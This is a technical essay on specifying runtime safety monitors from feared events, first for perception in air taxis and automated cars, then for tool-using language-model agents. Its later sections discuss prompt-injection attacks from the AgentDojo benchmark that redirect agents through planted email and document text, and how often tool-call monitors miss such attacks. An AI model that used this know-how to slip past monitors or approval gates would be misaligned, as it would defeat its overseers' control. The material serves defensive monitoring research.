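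Dario and colleagues defend the OOD monitor's high rejection rate by arguing that such corruptions are relatively rare. This defense is partly right. If 1% of images had medium noise, rejecting them all would add only 0.4 percentage points to the loss of availability. But the monitor also rejects 19% of the ordinary test images, so about 95% of its alarms would come from ordinary images, and the rarity of noise doesn't justify those alarms.

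Rare conditions also tend to affect many aircraft at once. Fog on one day in a hundred would make every air taxi in the city divert on the same day, to vertiports that are probably in fog too. A noisy camera affects only one aircraft, but that aircraft will still have the same camera at the next vertiport. Diverting works best for conditions the aircraft can leave behind, such as glare on one pad. For the others, the aircraft needs a way to land that doesn't depend on its camera.

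### Two driving benchmarks

*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) used the same three measures on street photographs. Its monitors predict from weather, light and image quality whether an object detector will miss something. Two standard trained classifiers again did little better than chance. By calculation from the published scores, 47% and 48% of the images they rejected contained a miss, compared with 46% for a random monitor. The paper's own monitor reached 55%, but it rejected only 3% of the images and had a safety gain of less than 2%.

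The picture changes when only dangerous misses count, meaning a failure to detect a stopped car directly ahead. These occurred in roughly half a percent of the images. A neural-network monitor caught about 85% of them, at the price of rejecting 77% of all images. The paper's own monitor cost little availability and caught none. The paper argues that its residual hazard is still comparable with that of the others, but there were only about ten dangerous misses in the whole test, too few to rank anything. (The safety gain and residual hazard should also add up to the same error rate for every monitor, and they don't quite, so small differences between the scores mean little.)

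*Drive the Thoughts* (2026) tests monitors for a driving model that produces written reasoning along with a planned path. For one test set, it rightly reports only how many alarms each monitor raised, because the set contains no safe cases and so can't reveal false alarms. The benchmark also compares the monitors' speed with the model's rate of ten plans a second. A correct alarm has no safety value if it arrives after the car has acted, which is easy to forget when scoring stored images.

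### From images to feared events

None of these percentages is an accident rate, so a residual hazard of 10.5% of images can't be compared with aviation's hourly targets until someone works out what the errors on those images lead to. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026), for example, cites a target of 10⁻⁹ per hour for flight control.

The safety case template by Salay and colleagues does this with a product of three probabilities:

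P(crash) = P(scenario) × P(error pattern | scenario) × P(crash | scenario and error pattern).

The scenario is a situation where an error could do harm, such as a stopped car ahead. The error pattern is a sequence of wrong answers that could cause that harm. Its probability depends on conditions such as rain or darkness, so engineers estimate it separately for each condition and weight the results by how often each condition occurs. The crash probability is less than 1 if some of these error sequences are harmless.

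*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* supplies numbers for the stopped car. The car drives at 40 km/h and meets a stopped car every 500 m, or 80 times an hour. The detector misses it in 23% of images. The tracking software forgets the stopped car after nine misses in a row, and five more lead to a crash, so the fatal pattern is 14 consecutive misses. What follows depends almost entirely on whether the misses persist:

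| If the misses are | Chance of 14 in a row | Crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.23¹⁴, or about 1 in a billion | About 1 in 10 million hours |
| All or nothing, so that the detector either sees a car throughout or never | 23% | About 18 an hour |

Both rows have the same score per image. The true result lies somewhere between them, and only a test on continuous video can show where.

Guerin and colleagues measured how far the two kinds of score can diverge. In a driving simulator, a pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars in front of a car with an emergency braking system. A monitor stopped the car if the image lost contrast or if an object suddenly appeared in front of it. The team ran the scene 53 times with different image faults and scored the same monitor in two ways:

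| Scored by | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong images | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

By the first score, the monitor removes three-quarters of the hazard with little downside. By the second, it prevents half of the accidents but cuts driving time by 80%, because a single false alarm stops the car for the rest of the run. There can have been only about eight accidents in the 53 runs, so "half" is a rough figure, but the loss of driving time is clear.

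Even a low false alarm rate produces frequent false alarms at this speed. In a simulation discussed again below, a monitor raised a false alarm in about 0.6% of its checks. At ten checks a second, that is about one every 17 seconds.

### When the fallback is dangerous

How much danger a monitor removes depends on the response to its alarms. Ferreira and colleagues found that most studies of machine-learning monitors don't investigate what the system should do after an alarm. The usual responses have their own risks. Handing control to a human driver is hazardous when there is little time to react, and emergency braking may be unsafe on a motorway.

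Guerin and colleagues studied a drone that has lost its position and must land in a city. A network proposes landing zones, and a monitor re-examines each at higher resolution and rejects any that seem to contain a road or a building. If no zone is left, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute wherever it is. When each proposed zone was judged separately, the monitor had a safety gain of 0.805 and a residual hazard of 0.195. The safety gain fell to 0.108 and the residual hazard rose to 0.212 when the evaluation used the place where the drone would actually come down. The results differ because a wrongly rejected zone may have been the only good one, and for some images the monitor made the landing more dangerous. The drone has already given up its mission, so the only harm from a false alarm is to safety.

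The same reasoning gives a break-even point for the air taxi. By the figures in its fault tree for an occupied pad, a persistent miss and a successful alarm, the monitor prevents at most

10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ × 0.8 = 8 × 10⁻⁸

descents onto a person per approach. Let a be the share of approaches that the monitor breaks off for no reason, and d the probability that such a diversion ends in an equally serious accident, for instance because the battery runs out. The monitor makes flying safer only if

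a × d < 8 × 10⁻⁸.

If 1 approach in 200 ends in a needless diversion, d must be below about 1 in 60,000. If the monitor rejected good approaches as often as the three runway monitors reject good images, d would have to be below about 1 in 4 million. The limit is even lower if some justified aborts fail. False alarms therefore belong in the safety analysis, although many engineers would treat them as a matter of convenience.

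### When the model and the monitor fail together

If a detector and a monitor each fail in 1 of 10,000 cases, they fail together in 1 of 100 million cases only if their failures are independent.

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) give the general formula in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* For two components that each fail with a small probability p,

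P(both fail) ≈ ρp + p²,

where ρ is the correlation between their failures, from 0 for independent failures to 1 for identical ones. With p = 10⁻⁴:

| Correlation | Both fail | Improvement over one component |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 100 million | 10,000 times |
| 0.01 | About 1 in 1 million | About 100 times |
| 0.2 | About 1 in 50,000 | 5 times |
| 0.6 | About 1 in 17,000 | Less than 2 times |

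A correlation of 0.01 would pass for independence in most fields, yet it destroys 99% of the expected benefit.

Dividing the formula by p gives the probability that the monitor fails when the detector has failed, which is about ρ + p. For the air taxi, this probability must not exceed 0.2. With a correlation of 0.6, the first path in the fault tree would lead to 6 descents onto a person per 100 million approaches instead of 2, almost twice the total allowed for all three paths.

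Gottschalk and colleagues measured correlations of 0.57 to 0.74 between the failures of paired networks that classified handwritten letters or small photographs. Training the two networks on separate data lowered the correlation, while changing the architecture or starting values made almost no difference. These were small networks on easy academic tasks, so the numbers don't carry over to a camera and a laser scanner. In a simplified test of using different sensors, networks that viewed three-dimensional digits from different directions had less correlated failures, but the failures were still far from independent.

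Engineers also can't easily test for independence. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that proving a sufficiently low correlation takes about as much data as proving the safety of the whole system directly, which the second component was supposed to make unnecessary. Bensalem and colleagues conclude that if failures may be correlated, a formal guarantee can't rely on the perception component's average failure rate and has to apply to the particular input the system is processing.

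### A better model can weaken its monitor

Shared failures also change over time, because developers keep retraining the model. In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) saved a driving network at five stages of its training and tested each version in 2,400 simulated scenarios, with and without a monitor that used a laser scanner to trigger emergency braking. In normal traffic, the unchanged monitor prevented 76% of the crashes the first version would have caused, but only 57% of those the last version would have caused.

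With twice as many vehicles on the road, the better driver made the car less safe:

| | Second version | Fifth version |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per km without the monitor | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Share of crashes that the monitor prevented | 75% | 60% |
| Crashes per km with the monitor | 0.17 | 0.20 |

Training had mostly removed the crashes that the monitor would have prevented. An engineer who measured the monitor's coverage with the second version and assumed it stayed the same would have underestimated the fifth version's crash rate by 39%, averaged over all traffic levels.

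All five versions drove very badly, and Terrosi and colleagues give the numbers only to show that the effect exists. Their set-up also made the monitor look better than it was, because it excluded accidents caused by false alarms, such as a rear-end collision after needless braking.

The effect doesn't depend on bad driving, though. Suppose the air taxi's detector misses 100 people over a long period, 80 of them standing in grey overalls and 20 lying down. The laser scanner, which finds 96% of standing people but only 40% of those lying down, catches about 85 of the 100. After the developers add thousands of pictures of grey overalls to the training data, the detector misses only 10 standing people but still misses 20 lying down. The scanner catches about 18 of these 30, so its coverage drops from 85% to 59%. The detector now misses 70% fewer people, but the number both miss falls only from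 about 15 to 12.

Terrosi and colleagues conclude that engineers must quantitatively assess the model and the monitor together every time the model changes. That is far more work than approving the monitor once and then updating the model freely, and avoiding that work is much of the appeal of a separate monitor.

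## What happens when a feared event is missing from the list?

The results so far concern dangers that somebody had already written down. A monitor raises no alarm about anything else, which can let an accident through in four ways:

| Gap | What is wrong | Air taxi example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing event | Nobody listed the event | Air from the rotors knocks over someone standing beside the pad |
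| Wrong property | The event is on the list, but the property doesn't prevent it | The monitor checks the pad but not the strip around it |
| Broken assumption | The property is right, but only under conditions that don't hold on this flight | On a hot day with a heavy load, the aircraft can't slow its descent as quickly as the formula assumes |
| Later change | The property was right when the aircraft entered service | The vertiport opens a café, and people start to cut across the pad |

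A missing event requires more hazard analysis, while a broken assumption may only require a monitor for that assumption. Outsiders often struggle to tell which gap caused an accident, because companies rarely publish their hazard lists. Accident investigations and recall reports are the best substitute for those lists.

### The Uber test vehicle, 2018

On 18 March 2018, an SUV running Uber's experimental driving software killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road, outside a crosswalk, in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash and reconstructed the software's output almost moment by moment.

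The software predicted where an object would go from its class and its earlier positions, but it ignored the earlier positions whenever the class changed. It assumed no destination for pedestrians away from a crosswalk, though it could still predict that they would cross if it kept classifying them as pedestrians. It never classified this woman as one:

| Time before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
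|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 s | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 s | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane |
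| 1.2 s | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane |

At 1.2 s, the software registered an emergency. Uber was worried about false alarms, so it had programmed the software to wait one second before braking, to verify the hazard or let the operator take over. After that second, the software could brake hard only if this would avoid the collision altogether. It was too late for that, so the SUV sounded an alert and began to slow gently. It hit the woman at about 63 km/h. The operator had been looking down until about a second before the impact.

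A property that could have caught the danger would ignore the object's class:

if an object's measured movement would take it into the car's lane before the car has passed, the distance to it must exceed the stopping distance.

Within Uber's limits on braking, the SUV needed about 42 m to stop from 72 km/h. By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, it was 50 m from the point of impact 2.6 s before the collision. With the one-second delay, it needed 62 m to stop, and it was 74 m away 3.9 s before the collision. A monitor that kept all of the woman's positions could therefore have stopped the SUV in time. It would also brake for many people who walk up to the edge of a lane and wait.

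Uber had obviously considered that its cars might hit pedestrians, so this was mainly a case of a wrong safety property. It could also count as a missing event, since Fortune (2019) quotes the NTSB's finding that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The classification depends on how broadly the list describes events. An entry such as "the car hits a person" covers nearly every case, but it doesn't prompt anyone to ask how the software would handle someone crossing mid-block.

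The fallback also had a gap, because Uber relied on the operator to stay attentive. A monitor could have checked that she was, since a camera inside the SUV was already pointing at her. According to the NTSB, Uber rarely reviewed its operators' behaviour and had stopped putting a second operator in each car. Uber added real-time attentiveness checks after the crash.

### The Cruise robotaxi, 2023

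On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard but hit her, then stopped. It then moved again to pull over and dragged her about 6 m.

According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software could respond to a collision by pulling over or staying where it was, depending on where the impact was, how severe it seemed and who else was involved. It classified this impact as a side collision and responded by pulling over. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports a finding by Exponent, an engineering consultancy, that the car's sensors had detected the Nissan hitting the woman, but she then fell out of the laser scanner's view.

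A suitable property would be:

after an impact, the car must not move until it has located everyone it detected close by just before.

The car seems to have had the information for this check. The rule would sometimes leave a car blocking traffic because a pedestrian had walked off behind a van, but that is a minor problem after a collision.

This looks like a broken assumption. Staying put after some collisions and pulling over after others was sensible, but the rule relied on classifying the impact correctly, and Cruise found that this could fail when the person was low on the ground. The list of feared events may also have been incomplete. Cruise did not include its hazard analysis in the recall report, so it is unclear whether anyone had listed "the car drives off with somebody underneath". Cruise meant the pull-over to reduce risk, and analysts can easily forget to ask what harm a safety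 measure could do.

### Waymo and school buses, 2025 and 2026

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm. In the autumn of 2025, some of Waymo's driverless cars slowed or stopped for such buses, then drove on while the signals were still active.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this to two rules that are each reasonable. A car should stay stopped for the bus, and it should not obstruct priority vehicles, which include school buses. On 20 August 2025, Waymo released software that predicted other road users' intentions in a new way. With this version, a waiting car sometimes calculated that it was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and it moved off to clear the way. The property that would have caught this is:

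once the car has stopped for a school bus, it must stay still until the red lights are off and the stop arm is in.

The conflict between the rules was a dormant fault until a change in another part of the software activated it. This case therefore counts as a later change, although the change was in the car rather than the street. SMOF's last step checks that strategies don't conflict and is meant to find such faults, but engineers would have to repeat it for every release.

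Waymo had installed a fix in all 3,067 affected cars by 17 November, but violations continued. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one in Austin, Texas, on 12 January. A Waymo car stopped for a bus that was picking up children and asked a remote assistant whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. (Five other vehicles passed the bus too.)

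This time the gap was a broken assumption that the assistant's answer was right, which the car's safety depended on. A stricter property would require the car to treat the signals as active as long as its own cameras left any doubt. This would delay the car only briefly, because the bus soon drives on.

The August release was probably not the only cause. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports nine violations in Atlanta since May 2025. On 9 November 2026, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate. Most of the incidents happened after Waymo had completed the fix, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo responded that it had received no citations since March.

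### Looking for missing events

ISO 21448, the car safety standard for harm that occurs without a malfunction, divides scenarios into four classes according to whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Developers have to make the known hazardous scenarios acceptably safe and search for unknown hazardous ones so that those can be addressed too.

Developers can miss a scenario that people living nearby know well. At the NTSB's request, the city of Tempe counted pedestrians on the stretch of road where the Uber SUV had crashed. It found 66 in one day, though a musical event may have raised the number. The strip between the two carriageways had brickwork that looked like a footpath, and signs telling people not to cross there. Uber had mapped this route in detail, including its signs. Its developers could have found the scenario without any test driving by asking why the signs were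 there.

Near misses are another source, and they are far more common than accidents. Waymo's monitoring identified the first school-bus event, on 22 September 2025, but much of the later evidence came from outside the company. Austin's school district documented 23 violations with cameras on its buses. According to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), the regulator began its investigation after a media report about a single incident.

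Developers should expect to need such outside evidence. If a car's software calculates that it should drive past a bus, its log may show only an ordinary manoeuvre. For the air taxi, a fixed camera at the vertiport could serve the same purpose as the bus camera. Engineers could compare its footage with the aircraft's record of each landing and look for people the aircraft never registered.

Herd and colleagues describe collecting field data in *shadow mode*, in which a model processes live data but its output doesn't affect the vehicle. A new person detector could run alongside the old one for months before it controlled a landing. This would reveal where the two disagree, but it can't fully show what the aircraft would do with the new detector's output.

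When a feared event is missing from the list, engineers have to revise the safety case. *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems* (Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues, 2024) summarises a week-long seminar of researchers and industrial engineers, who agreed that developers must keep a safety case up to date with evidence from the field. They also regarded verifying the decisions that AI makes in unforeseen situations as an unsolved problem.

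A revision needs enough data to show that the repair worked. Waymo says its cars safely handle thousands of school-bus encounters a week. If that means 3,000, the cars had about 6,000 encounters in the two weeks between the end of the repair and the decision to issue a recall. Even with no violations, 6,000 encounters can only show that the violation rate is below about 1 in 2,000. At that rate, the fleet could still pass more than one stopped school bus a week.

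### How much driving would be enough?

If an event occurs at random at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability of T hours without one is e^(−λT). To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below λ, this probability must be at most 5%, so

T = 3.0 / λ.

For a rate of 1 in 10 million hours, the required test time T is about 30 million hours. If the event happens once during the test, T rises to about 47 million hours.

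A hundred air taxis that each fly 2,000 hours a year would need 150 years to collect 30 million hours. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, according to NHTSA. If they averaged 20 miles an hour, they would need almost six years to collect as many hours.

After its accident, Cruise estimated that its software could cause another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Before the accident, its cars had driven just over five million miles without injuring a pedestrian. By the same formula, the fault had only a 5% to 39% chance of showing up in that distance.

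Software updates make the problem worse. Waymo's fleet would need 15 weeks to drive the 30 million miles that could rule out a rate of 1 in 10 million miles. The version with the school-bus fault was on the road for less than 13 weeks before Waymo finished replacing it across the fleet. Strictly speaking, each update restarts the count unless engineers can argue that the old evidence still applies.

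Even 30 million hours of testing would not complete the list. Suppose there are 100 different unlisted events, each happening on average once in a billion hours. Together they happen about once in 10 million hours, so the test would reveal about three of them. If engineers prevented those three, the combined rate would fall by only 3%.

The formula also assumes a constant rate, but 30 million hours in sunshine provide little evidence about the rate in fog. Herd and colleagues note that complete statistical evidence for a whole system is usually neither available nor required. Safety cases combine numbers for some components with arguments for the rest, which makes the hazard analysis even more important.

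### Can an anomaly detector cover unlisted events?

An anomaly detector, such as the OOD monitors described earlier, doesn't need a list of hazards, so it might catch events missing from the list. The objection to relying on one is that an alarm has to trigger some response, and nobody can choose the right response to an unknown danger.

Each side can cite one of these accidents. The Uber software repeatedly changed its classification of the same object within a few seconds, which was a clear anomaly, and slowing down would have been right whatever the cause. In the Cruise accident, the impact was a clear anomaly, and the car responded with a manoeuvre that is often safe after a collision but made this one worse. The school-bus violations support neither side, because a bus stopping to pick up children is not abnormal.

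A Waymo car had the same problem on 20 April 2026. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes how the empty car detected potentially impassable flood water on a road with a speed limit of 64 km/h but drove into it at reduced speed. Slowing down is a reasonable response to most unusual things on a road, but a car needs to stop for deep water. As a temporary remedy, Waymo kept its cars off faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding, in effect narrowing the operational design domain.

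Software might identify the danger once the alarm goes off, but early results are discouraging. In *Output Type Before Quality*, Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues (2026) took 1,996 recorded driving clips and degraded the images in seven ways, such as with fog, rain or darkness. They then trained a program to diagnose the cause from signals further along in the system. It was right about 30% of the time, no better than always guessing the most common answer. This was a small part of one study of one driving model, so better diagnosis may be possible.

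The objection is right about specific responses, but an alarm without a known cause is still useful if one response is safe against nearly everything that could have set it off. For an air taxi at 40 m with a full battery, holding its height for a few seconds is probably such a response. At 6 m, there may be none, because the aircraft should climb if somebody is on the pad but land if a motor is failing. Engineers can work out in advance which phases of a flight have a general response, and let anomaly alarms control the aircraft only in those phases. They should investigate unexplained alarms from every phase, since these are one of the few ways to discover a missing event before it hurts anyone.

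### What the law requires after deployment

In the United States, NHTSA's Standing General Order 2021-01 requires companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles. After a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, the company informed NHTSA the same day and filed the required report five days later. The order covers crashes, so it doesn't require a report when a car illegally passes a school bus without hitting anyone. Manufacturers must also report safety defects and remedy them through recalls.

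A report is useful only if it includes the facts that matter. A law firm hired by Cruise and General Motors found that more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials on the day after the accident (Cruise, 2024). Cruise's staff intended to let a video show what had happened, but connection problems probably disrupted the video in three of the meetings, and the staff did not mention the dragging themselves. Three weeks after the accident, California suspended the company's permit for driverless operation.

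According to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026), rules adopted on 28 April 2026 gave California's Department of Motor Vehicles the more selective power to restrict part of a fleet's operation. The rules also let police cite companies for their cars' traffic violations.

On 11 November, the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all freeways in the state because they kept entering construction zones. Waymo had already issued a recall for this problem, which its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes to software that failed to recognise the zones or gave priority to avoiding other hazards. The company updated the software in June, but three cars later entered another closed construction area. The ban will last until Waymo shows that its corrections work, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways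 after construction zone incidents*.

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to monitor them throughout their lifetime. Providers must follow a written plan, collect and analyse performance data, and check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. The Act leaves cars and aircraft to their own sectors' rules, so the article doesn't apply to them directly. For fully automated cars, EU type-approval rules from 2022 require manufacturers to report safety-relevant occurrences in service.

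The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk systems, and 2 August 2027 for AI in products already covered by EU product safety law. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed in its Digital Omnibus package to postpone these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), published its guide to Article 72 before lawmakers had approved the package, so developers should take their dates from the current text of the Act.

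AESIA advises providers to choose what they measure based on their existing risk management. A monitoring plan based only on this has the same gaps as the list of feared events. Organisations that use the system can help fill those gaps, because they must report anomalous behaviour to the provider even if nobody had listed it as a risk.

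## Can the same method specify monitors for language-model agents?

Engineers can still start from a feared event when they specify monitors for a language-model agent, but the later steps of the derivation change. Such an agent works in a loop. The model reads a request, chooses a software tool such as a file reader or an email program, receives the result, and chooses again until it judges the task done. Some agents direct a robot the same way, with commands such as "pick up" and "pour".

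For a language-model agent, the system boundary is wherever a tool call takes effect. An unsafe plan in the model's working text harms nobody until a tool carries it out, so the monitor usually sits between the model and its tools and checks each call before it runs. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace what agents do, notes that these agents need checks on tool arguments and downstream effects as well as on text. Monitoring them is easier in one respect than monitoring an air taxi, which keeps descending during the check. An email can usually wait, although it can't be recalled once sent.

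An agent's intended behaviour is harder to specify than a person detector's, because designers fix the detector's job before it enters service, whereas part of the agent's job depends on each request. Sending the quarterly figures to an outside address is usually a leak, but it is correct if the user has asked the agent to send them to the auditor. The agent's outputs are also open-ended, so engineers can't list every email it might write, but they can list its tools and set limits that hold whatever the user asks for. In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) recommend building agents for narrow tasks, because precise safety requirements are difficult to write for an agent that can do almost anything.

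### An office agent that sends email

Suppose a company has an agent that reads files and sends email for its staff. The feared event is that confidential information reaches someone outside the company. The agent's allocated behaviour is to use confidential files for the user's work but keep their contents out of external email, unless the file's owner agrees.

No sensor measures whether an email gives away a secret. The engineers therefore choose a stricter property that depends only on the record of tool calls. If ◆ means "at some earlier point in the session", the property is

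□ (send(m) ∧ external(m) ∧ ◆ read_marked → approved(m)).

After the agent has read a file marked confidential, it must not send a message m to an external address unless the file's owner has approved that message. The monitor needs the file's label, the recipient's address, the order of the calls and a record of approvals. If the property would fail, it keeps the email as a draft and asks the owner. Two sessions show how this works:

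| Session | Tool call | Monitor's response |
|---|---|---|
| Morning | Read the salary list, which is marked | Records the reading |
| Morning | Email a summary to the head of personnel | Allows it, because the address is internal |
| Morning | Email a caterer to order lunch for twelve | Holds it |
| Afternoon | Read meeting notes, which nobody has marked, about closing the Leeds office in May | Records nothing |
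| Afternoon | Email a supplier that "deliveries to Leeds may end after spring" | Allows it |

The monitor holds the harmless lunch order because it checks the sequence of calls and ignores the text. It lets the email about Leeds through, although the email reveals the closure, because the notes had no label. Ignoring the text also has an advantage, since the monitor would have held the email if the notes had been labelled, even though the email and the notes share hardly any words.

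The engineers could reduce the needless holds by having a fresh copy of the agent, which has never seen the salary list, write to the caterer. For the same reason, resetting the monitor's record at lunchtime is safe only if the engineers also clear the agent's memory of the morning's files.

Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested a related rule on recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which text planted in emails and documents tries to redirect an agent. Their rule flags an email if the recipient has not appeared as a contact in an earlier tool result. On the benchmark's office tasks, they compared it with a rule that flags everything the agent sends or shares:

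| Rule | Successful attacks flagged | Ordinary runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Flag everything sent or shared | 42.5% | 15.2% |
| Flag only email to unknown recipients | 39.2% | 10.9% |

There were only 46 ordinary runs, so the improvement amounts to two fewer false alarms. In a larger comparison of 1,376 ordinary runs with various models, the narrower rule removed 37 false alarms and added none. Even the broad rule missed more than half of the successful attacks, presumably because most of them caused harm in other ways, which would need their own feared events.

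Kekatos and colleagues couldn't test the approval condition because in all 6,899 recorded runs, the user speaks once at the start and never gets a chance to approve anything. They propose recording twelve fields for every event, including the time, the recipient, the source of the data and an approval number. Developers of an office agent need much the same record, since a monitor can't check an approval that was only given in conversation and never recorded.

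### Deriving the rules from hazards

Doshi and colleagues derive their rules with a version of STPA, which treats safety as a control problem. They list the people an agent affects, what each of them values, and the loss that would follow if the agent failed them. They then look for behaviour that could cause each loss and turn the important cases into requirements.

One example is a calendar agent that resolves clashes between appointments. A user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, which clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and tells the user's colleagues why, even though nobody has attacked it and every tool has worked correctly.

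The analysis yields two rules for this agent. First, an email must not contain event details that are private to people other than its recipient, unless the user agrees. The rule treats all details of an event as private from anyone who isn't attending, so it doesn't depend on a model classifying a medical appointment as sensitive. Second, whenever the agent changes an event, its next step must be to email every attendee.

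A gate can enforce the first rule by refusing every other call until the emails have gone out, but it can't make the agent write them. No such gate could enforce a looser rule that the emails must go out "eventually". Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, proves this for a rule that a confirmation must eventually follow a payment. The gate can't retract a payment once it has gone through, and blocking it beforehand would also stop payments that would have been confirmed. The two calendar rules can also leave the agent stuck. If it keeps mentioning the treatment in its email, one rule blocks the email and the other blocks every other call.

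Doshi and colleagues sort permitted and forbidden sequences into four groups: those the system always blocks, those it requires, those it allows without asking, and those that need the user's confirmation. They reserve confirmation for decisions that could lead to a real loss, because people who see too many requests start approving them out of habit. The rules also need trustworthy labels on data and tools, but the Model Context Protocol, the common standard for connecting agents to tools, does not require them.

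Without the rules, a model checker quickly found a sequence in the design that leaked private data. With the rules, it found none among all sequences up to a fixed length, and harmless rescheduling remained possible. This is good evidence that the rules are consistent and leave the agent some freedom, but the check did not test a working agent and assumed that the labels were correct.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a language-model assistant that helps engineers perform hazard analyses. One hazard was that the assistant emails a report while validation errors remain unresolved. The analysis produced 29 principles, and the developers linked each one to the point in the code that enforces it. This is worth copying because a principle that appears only in the model's instructions depends on the model following it.

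### What happens when engineers enforce written rules

Most published systems start from an existing list of risks or company policy. In *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025), each rule has a triggering event, a condition to check, and a response, such as stopping or asking the user. For example, before a money transfer, the monitor can check whether the recipient is a family member and ask the user if not.

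Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, use a language model to turn a written policy into such rules and ordinary software to enforce them. They tested the result on simulated customer-service conversations for an airline and a shop. The two studies measured different things, so the rows below are not a ranking:

| Test | Violations without rules | With rules | Tasks completed without rules | With rules |
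|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec, robot tasks | Up to 79% of hazardous tasks carried out, depending on the hazard | 0% | 58.6% of safe tasks | 54.3% |
| NOMOS, airline | 66.3% of calls that change data | 2.6% | 39.2% | 47.6% |
| NOMOS, shop | 30.8% of calls that change data | 6.9% | 52.4% | 50.2% |

The checks added negligible delay in both studies. AgentSpec's took one to three milliseconds in runs of 10 to 25 seconds, and NOMOS's took about three microseconds.

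Rules don't always reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. The airline agent completed more tasks with the rules because it could make a new plan after a refusal, and 66.3% of the changes it had been making broke the policy. That figure depends on a strict reading, under which the customer must confirm every change separately. If one "yes" covers several announced changes, it falls to 36.8%.

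AgentSpec's 0% shows that the rules can express the hazards in the test, but not that the list of hazards is complete, because Wang and colleagues wrote the rules from the benchmark's descriptions of the risks. They also tested an agent that writes and runs programs. The rules stopped 333 programs for a person to inspect, by a count from their published results, and the inspectors judged 58 (about one in six) harmless.

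The NOMOS study shows how rules can go wrong. The shop's policy requires the agent to identify the customer before any action. The language model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was identified, including the two that look up customers, so no conversation could get started. In one experiment without automatic checks on the drafts, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 shop rules could not work at all. Yu and colleagues also replayed old conversations and found that a telephone company rule that had passed all those checks would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests in successful conversations.

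One mistaken rule passed every check. It stopped passengers with the cheapest tickets from changing either cabin or flights, although the airline's policy lets them change cabin. The hand-written rules used for comparison contained the same mistake, so the refusals looked correct. The compiler also drew rules from only 6 of the 8 sections of the policy, and the violation rate would not include breaches of a clause missing from both sets of rules.

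A company policy also differs from a hazard analysis. The ban on changing cheap tickets, for example, mainly protects revenue, but breaking it counts as much as any other violation. The 2.6% therefore measures non-compliance and can't be used as a rate of harm.

### Runtime assurance contracts

If a rule requires approval, someone has to give it. *Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) proposes a *runtime assurance contract*, which sets out how an agent's authority changes as evidence comes in. The contract covers which actions the agent may take, which components may perform them, what happens after a failed check, who reviews doubtful cases, and what the system must record. It also contains mandatory checks called hard gates. An action goes ahead only if every gate passes, and a result of "unknown" counts as a failure.

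For the office agent, the entry for marked files might be:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Signal | File labels, recipients' addresses and the order of calls, checked before every email |
| Limit | No external recipient once the agent has read a marked file |
| Response | Keep the email as a draft and ask the file's owner |
| Deadline | Four hours, after which the email stays unsent and the user receives a notice |
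| Responsible party | The owner approves; the security team maintains the labels and the list of internal addresses |

If the label service is down, the result is "unknown" and the email waits. If the owner is on holiday, the email also waits, because under the contract a missed deadline never counts as approval. An approval applies to one version of the message, so the agent can't add a recipient afterwards.

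The contract also requires enough reviewers. If 1,000 employees each trigger two requests a day and each request takes a minute to judge properly, the company needs about 33 hours of reviewing a day. If the owners don't have that time, they will either approve requests without reading them or leave the emails unsent.

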